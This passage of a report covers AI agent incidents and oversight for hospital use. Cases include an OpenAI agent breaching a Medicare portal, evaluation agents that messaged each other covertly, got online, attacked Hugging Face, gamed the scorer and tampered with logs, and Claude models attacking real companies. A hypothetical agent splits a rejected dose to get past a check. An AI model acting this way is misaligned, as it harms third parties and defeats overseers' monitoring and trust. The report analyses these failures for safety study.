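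The direct harm was small. The portal held aggregated figures and no patient histories, as defence minister Richard Marles explained (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI's accounts differ on whether the model accessed credentials. OpenAI reported no evidence of this in its 10 September email to the Australian government, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

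OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. This agent in effect pursued an answer from any source, and it continued after the portal rejected its requests. Only OpenAI's training records could show whether training had strengthened that goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and to get online. From 11 July, agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and some also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

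In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that they developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers, and also tried to tamper with logs.

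Most of the agents already had the correct flag, according to OpenAI. They continued because they had read the evaluation's published code and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's own version made no such check, so the intrusion could not have raised their scores. An agent that aimed only to find the flag would have stopped after finding it, so continuing for days fits an agent that aims to satisfy the scoring program as it understands it.

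Impossible tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A pharmacy agent would face a similar problem if it needed an answer from a doctor who never replied. An agent is more likely to finish a task by unacceptable means if it has no acceptable way to report that it cannot finish. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

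Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity on the board "clearly unethical". A few well-behaved runs are therefore weak evidence about what a model will do in the next run.

The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The first unauthorised messages between agents date from May, so the origins of the behaviour fell outside that period.

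### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It disclosed the three incidents on 30 July.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live business data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

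The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real, but continued. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then mistakenly concluded that it was in a simulation. The internal model stopped once it worked out that its target was real.

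Mythos 5's mistake resembles the invented 70 kg in the pharmacy. It adopted a false belief and based every later step on it, even when real computers began to install the package. A sound goal offers little protection if the agent is wrong about where it is. Opus 4.7 is harder to excuse because its own reasoning contained the fact that should have stopped it.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

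| Incident | Setting | Began | Discovered | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | Public use | Not stated by ASD | Not stated by ASD | Not stated by ASD |
| Medicare portal | Training and evaluation | 19 June | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | OpenAI, in a review of past runs |
| Hugging Face | Evaluation | 11 July | By 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
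| Anthropic's three incidents | Evaluation | April, for the earliest | 23–24 July, about three months later | Anthropic, in a review of past runs |

The Medicare dates come from government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The agency's own systems had not detected the intrusion. Two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into had not detected those intrusions either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

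Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner, but OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, 68 days before a security alert started the investigation that uncovered the attack. One of OpenAI's teams saw such messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not grasp the significance of either. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI's agents had used and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

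OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. The Medicare and Anthropic incidents were discovered only because the companies had kept records of old runs and the Hugging Face attack gave them a reason to read those records.

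### Misaligned goals or loose permissions

Anthropic describes its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. It had asked the models to attack and told them they were offline, but had left them online by mistake. It found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. If this reading is right, the main remedy is to configure tests properly and give agents less access.

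OpenAI's results partly support this view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the standing instructions and safety checks that OpenAI uses in its public products. In a later test built on ExploitGym, using ChatGPT's normal set-up cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor that could exceed 100.

But loose permissions cannot explain everything. OpenAI's agents had much the same opportunities, yet some attacked Hugging Face and others refused. The related cheating had also become more common during training. In the Medicare case, the agent's task was to look things up online, so it could reach the portal without a misconfigured test. OpenAI had tested the isolation that its agents defeated, whereas Anthropic had left a connection open by accident.

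The misaligned-goal reading does not require malice, because an agent can cause damage while pursuing a high score without having any interest in the damage. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Misconfiguration explains most of what happened in Anthropic's tests well, but it explains the Hugging Face attack poorly. An agent's permissions limit how much damage a wrong goal can do, and its goal affects whether it stays within those permissions when it could get past them. Tighter permissions help whether the harm comes from misconfiguration or from the agent's goal, but which explanation is right affects whether a hospital could rely on permissions alone.

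### What carries over to hospitals and utilities

None of these incidents affected a patient's treatment or a physical process. The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases are the least like hospital work, because the developers had told the models to attack computers and had removed some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic counted break-ins to real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often an agent would falsely close a query.

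A utility may rely on the separation between a plant's office network and the computers that control its pumps. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents overcame a separation that the company's engineers had tested, so a plant also needs to watch for activity that crosses the boundary. A maintenance agent with no instruction to attack anything may be far less likely than those agents to try to cross it.

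The Medicare case is closer to hospital work because it began with an ordinary research question and a denied request. Hospital software routinely denies requests, for instance when a user lacks permission to open a record. But the model was experimental, and a hospital would normally buy one with more safeguards.

The gym booking case most closely resembles the pharmacy case. An agent in ordinary use changed a booking system to get what its user wanted, and this disadvantaged someone who had no part in the request. In a hospital, similar behavior could make a patient lose a place on the waiting list for surgery. But this is one incident, known from a news report and a short official notice, so it cannot show how often deployed agents do this.

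The detection delays may apply to the pharmacy more directly than the attacks do. A false closure there sets off no alarm, because the log shows a resolved query and the pharmacist sees a tidy draft. At four false closures a day, a 54-day delay would let 216 doubtful orders reach the pharmacist without a warning.

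## What would justify trusting an agent, and what a human supervisor adds

The hypothetical pharmacy sends an order only after a pharmacist approves it. If the agent has copied a wrong weight or falsely closed a query, her review may be the last chance to stop the order. Whether she catches the error depends on how closely she checks and how often the agent makes errors.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

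Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person with some goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as approving a draft without opening the patient's record. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, namely how well it does a given task under given conditions.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, distinguishes trust from reliance because workload and lack of time also affect whether people rely on a system. A pharmacist with 200 drafts waiting may approve one from an agent she distrusts. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that pharmacists trust the agent, let alone that it is trustworthy.

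Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. In a pharmacy, this means pharmacists have to rely on the agent only as far as it is reliable, and check closely where it often errs. Lee and See's example of over-trust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of under-trust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

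Trust also has to be specific. A pharmacist might reasonably trust the agent to multiply a dose by a weight, but not to report accurately which medicines it has checked. Lee and See call this functional specificity.

Daily experience is a poor guide to an agent's reliability. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which trust rises after a system's successes, falls faster after its failures, and settles with use. But people can respond only to failures they notice, so an agent whose errors nobody discovers will gain trust just as an agent that makes none would.

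### What a run without failures shows

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of making a dangerous error on any one order, and that errors on different orders are independent. The chance of *n* orders in a row without such an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, a tester can ask how large *p* could be before a run that long would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of less than 5%, the limit is the value of *p* at which

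(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

To support a claim of at most one dangerous error in 10,000 orders, the agent therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a dangerous error, which takes a month at 1,000 orders a day. If one dangerous error occurs, the same claim requires about 47,000 trials in total, with no second error.

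An agent with a true failure rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests, but this doesn't make it 95% probable that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

The bound also holds only for the kind of orders in the test. If 1% of the 30,000 orders are for children, the test includes 300 such orders, and the bound for children is 3/300, or one in 100. That is a hundred times weaker than the overall bound of one in 10,000, and children are the patients whose doses depend most on weight.

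Examiners also have to recognise failures. If they miss one dangerous error in five, the hospital needs 37,500 apparently clean trials instead of 30,000. An examiner who sees only the draft will pass every order based on a wrong patient weight in the record, however many trials the hospital runs.

### When the agent changes

The count of clean trials applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, with the same model, instructions and tools. Even a small change to any of these can change the failure rate by a large factor, and a change meant as an improvement can make the agent less reliable. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, one added instruction cut false answers about sixteenfold. In Asgari and colleagues' tests, an extra step meant to help GPT-4 write notes raised major hallucinations about sixfold.

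A tool can change while the agent using it stays the same. Suppose the supplier updates the record system so that a search for a missing weight returns an empty field marked "ok" instead of an error message. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, empty results led to false answers, while error messages did not. The hospital's 30,000 clean trials would all predate the update, so none would have tested the agent with the new response.

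An agent's performance can also worsen without any software change. CISA and its partners warn of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as it processes data unlike its training data, and note that changes to a production process can also affect the model's performance. In a hospital, the change might be a new drug or a new children's ward.

Earlier evidence still has some value after the agent changes. The hospital can store its test orders with the correct answers and run the new version on all of them, perhaps overnight. It would also need fresh orders, because an agent that a developer has adjusted until it passes the stored ones will do better on them than on real work. If the supplier replaces the model every month and the hospital tests only on live orders, each test will finish just as the next version arrives.

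### Why testing cannot show a rate of one in a billion

The rule of three also applies to hours of operation. To support the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Running day and night, a single system would take about 342,000 years to complete those hours, and a thousand copies would take about 342 years.

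Two papers published in 1993 examined whether anything could shorten the testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for software. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side. If each fails once in 1,000 hours, two will fail together about once in a million hours, provided their failures are independent. Testing that assumption at these rates would take as long as testing the whole system.

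Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that good engineering practice and other indirect evidence can strengthen the case, but not by enough. They also showed that someone who sees a system run for ten years without failure, and knows nothing else about it, has only about an even chance of seeing it run for another ten without failure.

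Both papers argue that nobody can demonstrate the required rate by testing, without claiming that such software is unsafe. They concern conventional software, but the argument applies at least as strongly to an agent, because its inputs include free text and its output can vary when the input is the same. The point about independence also applies to a second model that checks the first.

For the pharmacy, testing can establish an error rate of one in 10,000. An agent that could kill many people through a single error would need an error rate too low for testing to establish, so its designers would have to ensure that something else stops the error.

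### A safety case for the pharmacy agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Besides test results, it gives reasons to think the tests resemble real use, explains what happens when the agent errs, and states the conditions under which the argument no longer holds.

Suppose the hospital claims that at most one order in 100,000 will be dangerously wrong when it leaves the pharmacy, or fewer than four a year at 1,000 orders a day. A short, invented safety case might look like this:

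| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles only adults on general wards | The software refuses all other orders | A child registered as an adult |
| At most one draft in 10,000 is dangerous | 30,000 clean trials on orders from those wards | A new model, instruction or tool |
| The agent cannot invent a weight unnoticed | A separate program fetches every weight again | A wrong weight in the record itself |
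| The pharmacist stops nine in ten of the dangerous drafts | Training records and a written procedure | Nobody has measured this |

The claimed figure multiplies one in 10,000 by the one in ten dangerous drafts that the pharmacist is assumed to miss. Her catch rate is the least supported part of the calculation, because the training records show that she knows the procedure but not that she catches nine dangerous drafts in ten. If she catches only half, 18 dangerous orders a year reach patients. She may well catch a smaller share of these drafts than she does on average, because those that pass the other checks are likely to be the hardest to recognise.

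An organisation that writes a safety case usually wants to use the system, so it may look harder for supporting evidence than for objections. Someone with no stake in the outcome should therefore complete the last column.

### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the registered plan for a randomised trial of automation bias in doctors. The results appeared in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

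The trial gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors received the model's original recommendations, while the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing who was in which group.

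Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. No group worked without the model, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice.

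Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier randomised trial, found that access to a model did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than the doctors did. If a hospital only told its staff to be more sceptical, they would follow less bad advice but also ignore more good advice.

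*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the pharmacy's final check. In it, 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images, and accepted or rejected each one. Each pharmacist did 100 checks alone and 100 with an image-recognition model. Half the pharmacists saw only which features of the pill the model had matched, while the other half also saw how confident it was. Lester and colleagues chose the images so that the model was right in only 79% of cases, compared with its normal rate of more than 98%.

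| Situation | No AI | AI without confidence | AI with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine, AI approved it: pharmacist rejected it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong medicine, AI flagged it: pharmacist rejected it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right medicine, AI flagged it: pharmacist accepted it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All decisions: correct | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The first row matters most for patients but has the least evidence behind it. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong medicines that the AI had approved, so each group of 15 made 30 such decisions. The percentages correspond to 23 and 25 correct rejections. The harm from false alarms is better established, because each group made 240 decisions of that kind. The last row shows that even a model this unreliable improved the pharmacists' overall accuracy.

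Even without AI, the pharmacists missed nearly one wrong medicine in five. Human approval lets many errors through before automation bias has any effect.

One possible remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 pharmacists and the same kind of task. In one set of checks, the pharmacists saw the software's advice from the start. In another, they saw it only if it differed from their decision. When the software wrongly challenged a correct decision, their trust fell about two points more, on a 100-point scale, than when they had seen the same kind of mistake from the start. The effect was small and concerned trust, not the number of errors caught. Kim and colleagues cite conflicting results on accuracy. Doctors in one experiment diagnosed better when the advice came second, but veterinary radiologists in another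 did better when it came first.

### Warnings that people stop reading

The pharmacists in Lester and colleagues' trial worked for about an hour, but a hospital pharmacist would approve drafts all year. The best evidence on how repetition affects attention comes from medication alerts. For example, when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, the prescribing software displays a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning.

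Override rates for alerts are relevant to approving an agent's drafts because in both cases one click removes the prompt and lets the work continue, whether or not the person has read it. They don't measure automation bias, because overriding an alert means going against the machine, while approving a draft means going along with it.

Clinicians often override the great majority of medication alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, the software produced 323 alerts per 100 medicines ordered. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. A review, *Using shared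 clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites override rates from 49% to 96% across healthcare systems, with a median of 87%.

Many overrides are sensible. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often in a group of US primary-care practices. Reviewers judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. In the two Saudi hospitals, the alerts that staff most often overrode inappropriately were warnings about drug allergies.

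Many unimportant alerts make the important ones harder to notice. The same review describes a medical centre whose software produced 48 alerts per admission, of which about four (8%) were clinically significant. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed one hospital for 18 months and found that override rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts. This fits the idea that people get used to prompts and stop reading them, though those doctors may also have differed in other ways.

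High override rates are not inevitable. According to *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, doctors in another Saudi study overrode only 22% to 29% of alerts, depending on the type of visit. The systematic review *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found no consistent measure of alert fatigue across studies. An override rate alone cannot show whether a doctor was tired of alerts or had good reason to ignore them.

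### Letting agents act without review

With AI agents, the same problem is called approval fatigue. People who see many permission requests begin to grant them without reading them. In comments to US standards officials, Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, have named it as a weakness.

The best field data come from Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy, which also covered its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent carry out every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

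These figures could reflect fatigue or good calibration. A programmer who has learned where the agent tends to go wrong may do better to watch its work and step in than to approve every action. To tell which, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions each group let through. Programmers can also undo most changes to code, so a late interruption still helps them, but it doesn't help once a patient has taken the medicine.

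In industrial plants, relying on AI can also make human supervisors less capable over time. CISA and its partners warn that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. A plant whose safety case relies on manual takeover would then have to keep testing its operators as well as its software.

### How many bad orders reach patients

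The number of dangerous orders that reach patients is the number of drafts, multiplied by the share that are dangerous and by the share of those that the pharmacist misses. At 1,000 drafts a day, or 365,000 a year, the hypothetical pharmacy would have this many per year:

| Dangerous drafts | Pharmacist catches 50% | 77% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,825 | 840 | 365 | 37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 183 | 84 | 37 | 4 |
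| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 |

The 77% column uses the catch rate for wrong medicines that the AI had approved without showing its confidence. That rate is only a rough guide, because matching pills to a picture is different from judging a dose.

Pharmacies make errors without agents too. Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% despite pharmacists' checks, and an average of 1,215 prescriptions a week in a US community pharmacy. These figures imply about 18 errors a week per pharmacy, though many would be harmless. An agent working with a pharmacist could therefore improve medication safety and still let dangerous orders through.

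The table treats the share of dangerous drafts and the pharmacist's catch rate as separate, but they can affect each other. Suppose a better model halves the share of dangerous drafts, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and the pharmacist reads less carefully because she now finds an error only every few days. If her catch rate falls from 77% to 54%, 84 dangerous orders a year reach patients, the same number as before. In Lester and colleagues' trial, 24 of every 100 bottles held the wrong medicine. Errors are far rarer in a real pharmacy, so the trial may overstate how well pharmacists catch them.

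A hospital can measure its catch rate by planting dangerous drafts among the real ones and setting the dispensing system to block any that a pharmacist approves. If she catches 90 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 83% and 95%. This measurement would supply the evidence missing from the last row of the safety case. The planted drafts would have to include errors that look plausible on the screen, such as a dose of 465 mg next to a weight of 93 kg.

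### Few, informed and reversible approvals

Supporters of human oversight can reply that most of this evidence comes from badly designed oversight, such as a system that produces 323 alerts per 100 medicines, more than anyone will read. On this view, people supervise well if they have few decisions to make, the right information for each, and time to undo a mistake. Microsoft, for instance, has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

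Some evidence supports keeping prompts few. The medical centre that had shown 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system and cut alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on warnings that appear only if a patient's genes affect how the body handles certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Acceptance showed no sign of declining from 2020 to 2024, staying between 60% and 66% each year, though it varied from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care.

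The evidence for informed decisions includes *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026. Seventy-two doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light would also fail wherever all three models share the same false information.

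A hospital can also prevent doctors from overriding an alert with a careless click. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password before they could override an alert. They still overrode 65.3% of alerts, but only after hearing the pharmacist's reasons, and they knew about the warning when they prescribed each of the 111 pairs of drugs that should not be combined. The system made the decisions deliberate, but that doesn't prove they were right, and every override took up a pharmacist's time.

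Evidence that reversible actions improve oversight is weaker, and none of these trials tested it. In principle, if the pharmacy holds each approved order for an hour, a second check or a late reply from the doctor can still stop it, though urgent medicines cannot wait that long. The EU's AI Act requires that people can override or stop high-risk systems, but this only helps if somebody notices in time that an order is wrong.

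Limiting how many drafts the pharmacist reviews has its own drawback, because a person or program has to choose which ones she sees and may miss dangerous ones. Suppose a program refers 100 of the 1,000 daily drafts to her, including 80% of the dangerous ones. With more time for each, she catches 95% of the dangerous drafts she sees. Overall she stops 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, of the dangerous drafts, which is no better than the 77% she might have caught by hurrying through all 1,000. For her to stop 90% overall, the program would have to refer about 95% of the dangerous drafts.

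The program's choice of which patients to refer then matters as much as the pharmacist's attention. A rule that refers every patient whose recorded weights differ by more than a fifth would catch the woman recorded at both 42 kg and 93 kg, and could show the pharmacist both figures. If 93 kg were the only weight on file, the rule would have nothing to compare it with, and her order would go out without anyone reviewing it.

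## What it means for an agent's decisions to be auditable

Suppose the woman who weighs 42 kg receives 465 mg of the antibiotic instead of 210 mg and becomes ill. The hospital has to find out what its agent did, whether that broke a rule, and who was responsible. It can use only the evidence its software recorded at the time.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the ability to decide whether the agent followed policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make those judgments. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A hospital with skilled auditors may still be unable to audit an agent because the agent's log contains too little evidence.

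Monitoring means watching an agent while it runs, so that somebody can step in. Observability is how well engineers can see what is happening inside a running system, usually to fix faults. A typical observability tool displays each prompt and the name of each tool the agent used. Nian and colleagues point out that this display can omit approvals, the kinds of data involved and who made the request, all of which an auditor needs.

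Explainability means being able to say, in terms a person can understand, why a model produced a particular output. An auditor often does not need such an explanation. If the record shows that the agent closed a query before any doctor replied, the auditor can tell that the agent broke the hospital's rule without knowing how the model works. A convincing explanation of how the model arrived at 465 mg would also not show whether a pharmacist had approved the order.

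### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues begin with the conclusion an auditor should be able to reach and work backwards to the evidence it requires. They write the verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), and each part depends on one condition. For a falsely closed query in the invented pharmacy, a complete verdict might look like this:

| Condition | Part of the verdict | Example |
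|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | *s*, the action | The agent marked the query about the patient's weight as resolved |
| Coverage of the whole run | *c*, the context | No doctor had replied, and the draft then went to the pharmacist without a warning |
| Checkable policy | *ν*, "comply" or "violate" | Violate: only a doctor's reply may resolve a query |
| Attributable responsibility | *r*, the chain of responsibility | The agent, acting on the pharmacy manager's instruction to empty the queue |
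| Intact evidence | *σ*, the protection of the record | Nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them |

The scheme covers rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", but not rules such as "prescribe only what is clinically appropriate". An agent can therefore be fully auditable, comply with every checkable rule and still harm a patient. For example, if the hospital has no rule about conflicting weights, an order based on 93 kg may pass the audit.

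### How each condition can fail on its own

A log can list every action an agent took and still omit details an auditor needs. If it shows that the agent sent an order at 10:42 and that a named pharmacist had approved it, but leaves out the drug and the dose, an auditor can confirm the approval but cannot tell what the patient was supposed to receive. Nian and colleagues separately measure the share of relevant actions that are recorded and the share of necessary fields kept for each action. If a log records every order but keeps only two of the six necessary fields for each, the first measure is 100% and the second is 33%.

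A log can also omit events even when each of its entries is complete. Suppose the dispensing system rejects an order for 600 mg because it exceeds the limit for a single dose, and the agent drafts two orders for 300 mg instead. The pharmacist approves both. If the log omits the rejection, it contains two properly approved orders within the limit, and the auditor cannot discover that the agent got around a safety check. The number of missing steps matters too, since a log that covers nine of a run's ten phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

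An auditor cannot check whether an agent followed a policy if the log omits a detail needed to apply the policy. For example, a hospital might allow weight-based doses only if staff have weighed the patient within the past week. If the log records the order, the weight, the steps that led to the order and the people involved, but not the date of the weighing, the auditor can reconstruct everything the agent did without being able to tell whether the policy allowed it.

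If all the pharmacists approve orders through one shared account, the log shows that a pharmacist approved the order, which satisfies the rule, but not which pharmacist was responsible. Responsibility is also lost when one agent passes a task to another and the log records only the second.

Finally, an administrator may be able to edit the log's database without leaving a trace. Even if the log contains every necessary field and appears to meet all the other conditions, an auditor then cannot rule out that somebody added the approval after the patient fell ill. Techniques such as hash chains and digital signatures make later changes detectable.

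The conditions partly depend on one another. If a dose is missing from the record, the auditor also cannot check any rule about doses, and if somebody may have altered the record, every conclusion drawn from it is in doubt. Nian and colleagues acknowledge these dependencies. They have no formal proof that the five conditions are enough, and they say that agents with physical side effects might require more.

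### When the record cannot settle the question

Checking a rule against an audit record can give one of three results: "comply", "violate", or what Nian and colleagues call "undecidable" (⊥). An undecidable result means that the record lacks something the rule depends on, so more work by the auditor would not help.

The main proposition concerns a rule *π* that needs a set of fields *F*. The rule is undecidable if some field in *F* appears in none of the records, from any step in a run, that could help decide it. The proof is that deciding the rule requires every field in *F* to appear somewhere in those records. Adding more entries of the same kind does not help, because they all lack the same field.

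Suppose the pharmacy has a rule that a pharmacist must approve every order before the agent sends it. To check this, an auditor needs four fields:

- the order number
- the time the agent sent the order
- the approver's role
- the time of approval

The pharmacy's log has the first two. It also has every search, tool result and draft, about 40 entries per order. After a month at 1,000 orders a day, it contains 1.2 million entries on 30,000 orders, but an auditor cannot tell from them whether any order followed the rule. A report of "no violations found" would be true but misleading, because the auditor would have found no cases of compliance either. Adding the two missing fields would let the hospital check all future orders, but not those 30,000.

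An approval field that exists but is empty for one order could mean either that nobody approved the order or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues treat the general form of this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each phase. In the pharmacy, an "approval requested" entry with no later "approved" or "rejected" entry would at least show that the order had reached the approval stage.

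Taken literally, the proposition is too strong for rules with several parts. If a rule requires approval and also forbids doses above 500 mg, an order for 600 mg breaks it whether or not anyone approved the order. Splitting the rule in two solves this, since only the dose rule is then decidable. A hospital might also argue that its software cannot send an unapproved order, so every order in the log must have had approval. To support this, the hospital would need a record of which software version was running at the time and how it was configured.

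Nian and colleagues also tested how much an auditor can recover after the logs are gone. Their method leaves a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can detect. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the agent that had written it. When the researchers removed all labels identifying the agents, it still identified the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. But the pattern shows only which agent wrote a text, so an auditor could not use it to check whether a pharmacist had approved an order.

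One measure in the formal definition of auditability is the share of rules that an auditor can decide. Each organisation sets its own pass mark, and Nian and colleagues give no guidance on what it should be. By their convention, a system with no rules scores 100%. A hospital could therefore improve its score by deleting the approval rule, so the score means little without the list of rules.

### A scan of six open-source projects

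Nian and colleagues used the results of an automated scan to find out how far existing agents are from this standard. The scan covered six open-source agent projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct). The scanner, Agent Audit, reads a program's code without running it and flags patterns associated with security flaws. It produced 617 findings and classed 269 (44%) as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

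These figures measure security, not auditability, despite the scanner's name. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability because a system that accepts unchecked input cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. The link is plausible but loose, since a tool could accept any input and still log it accurately, and perfect input checks do not ensure that a tool logs anything. The scan did not test whether an auditor could reconstruct a run of any of the six agents.

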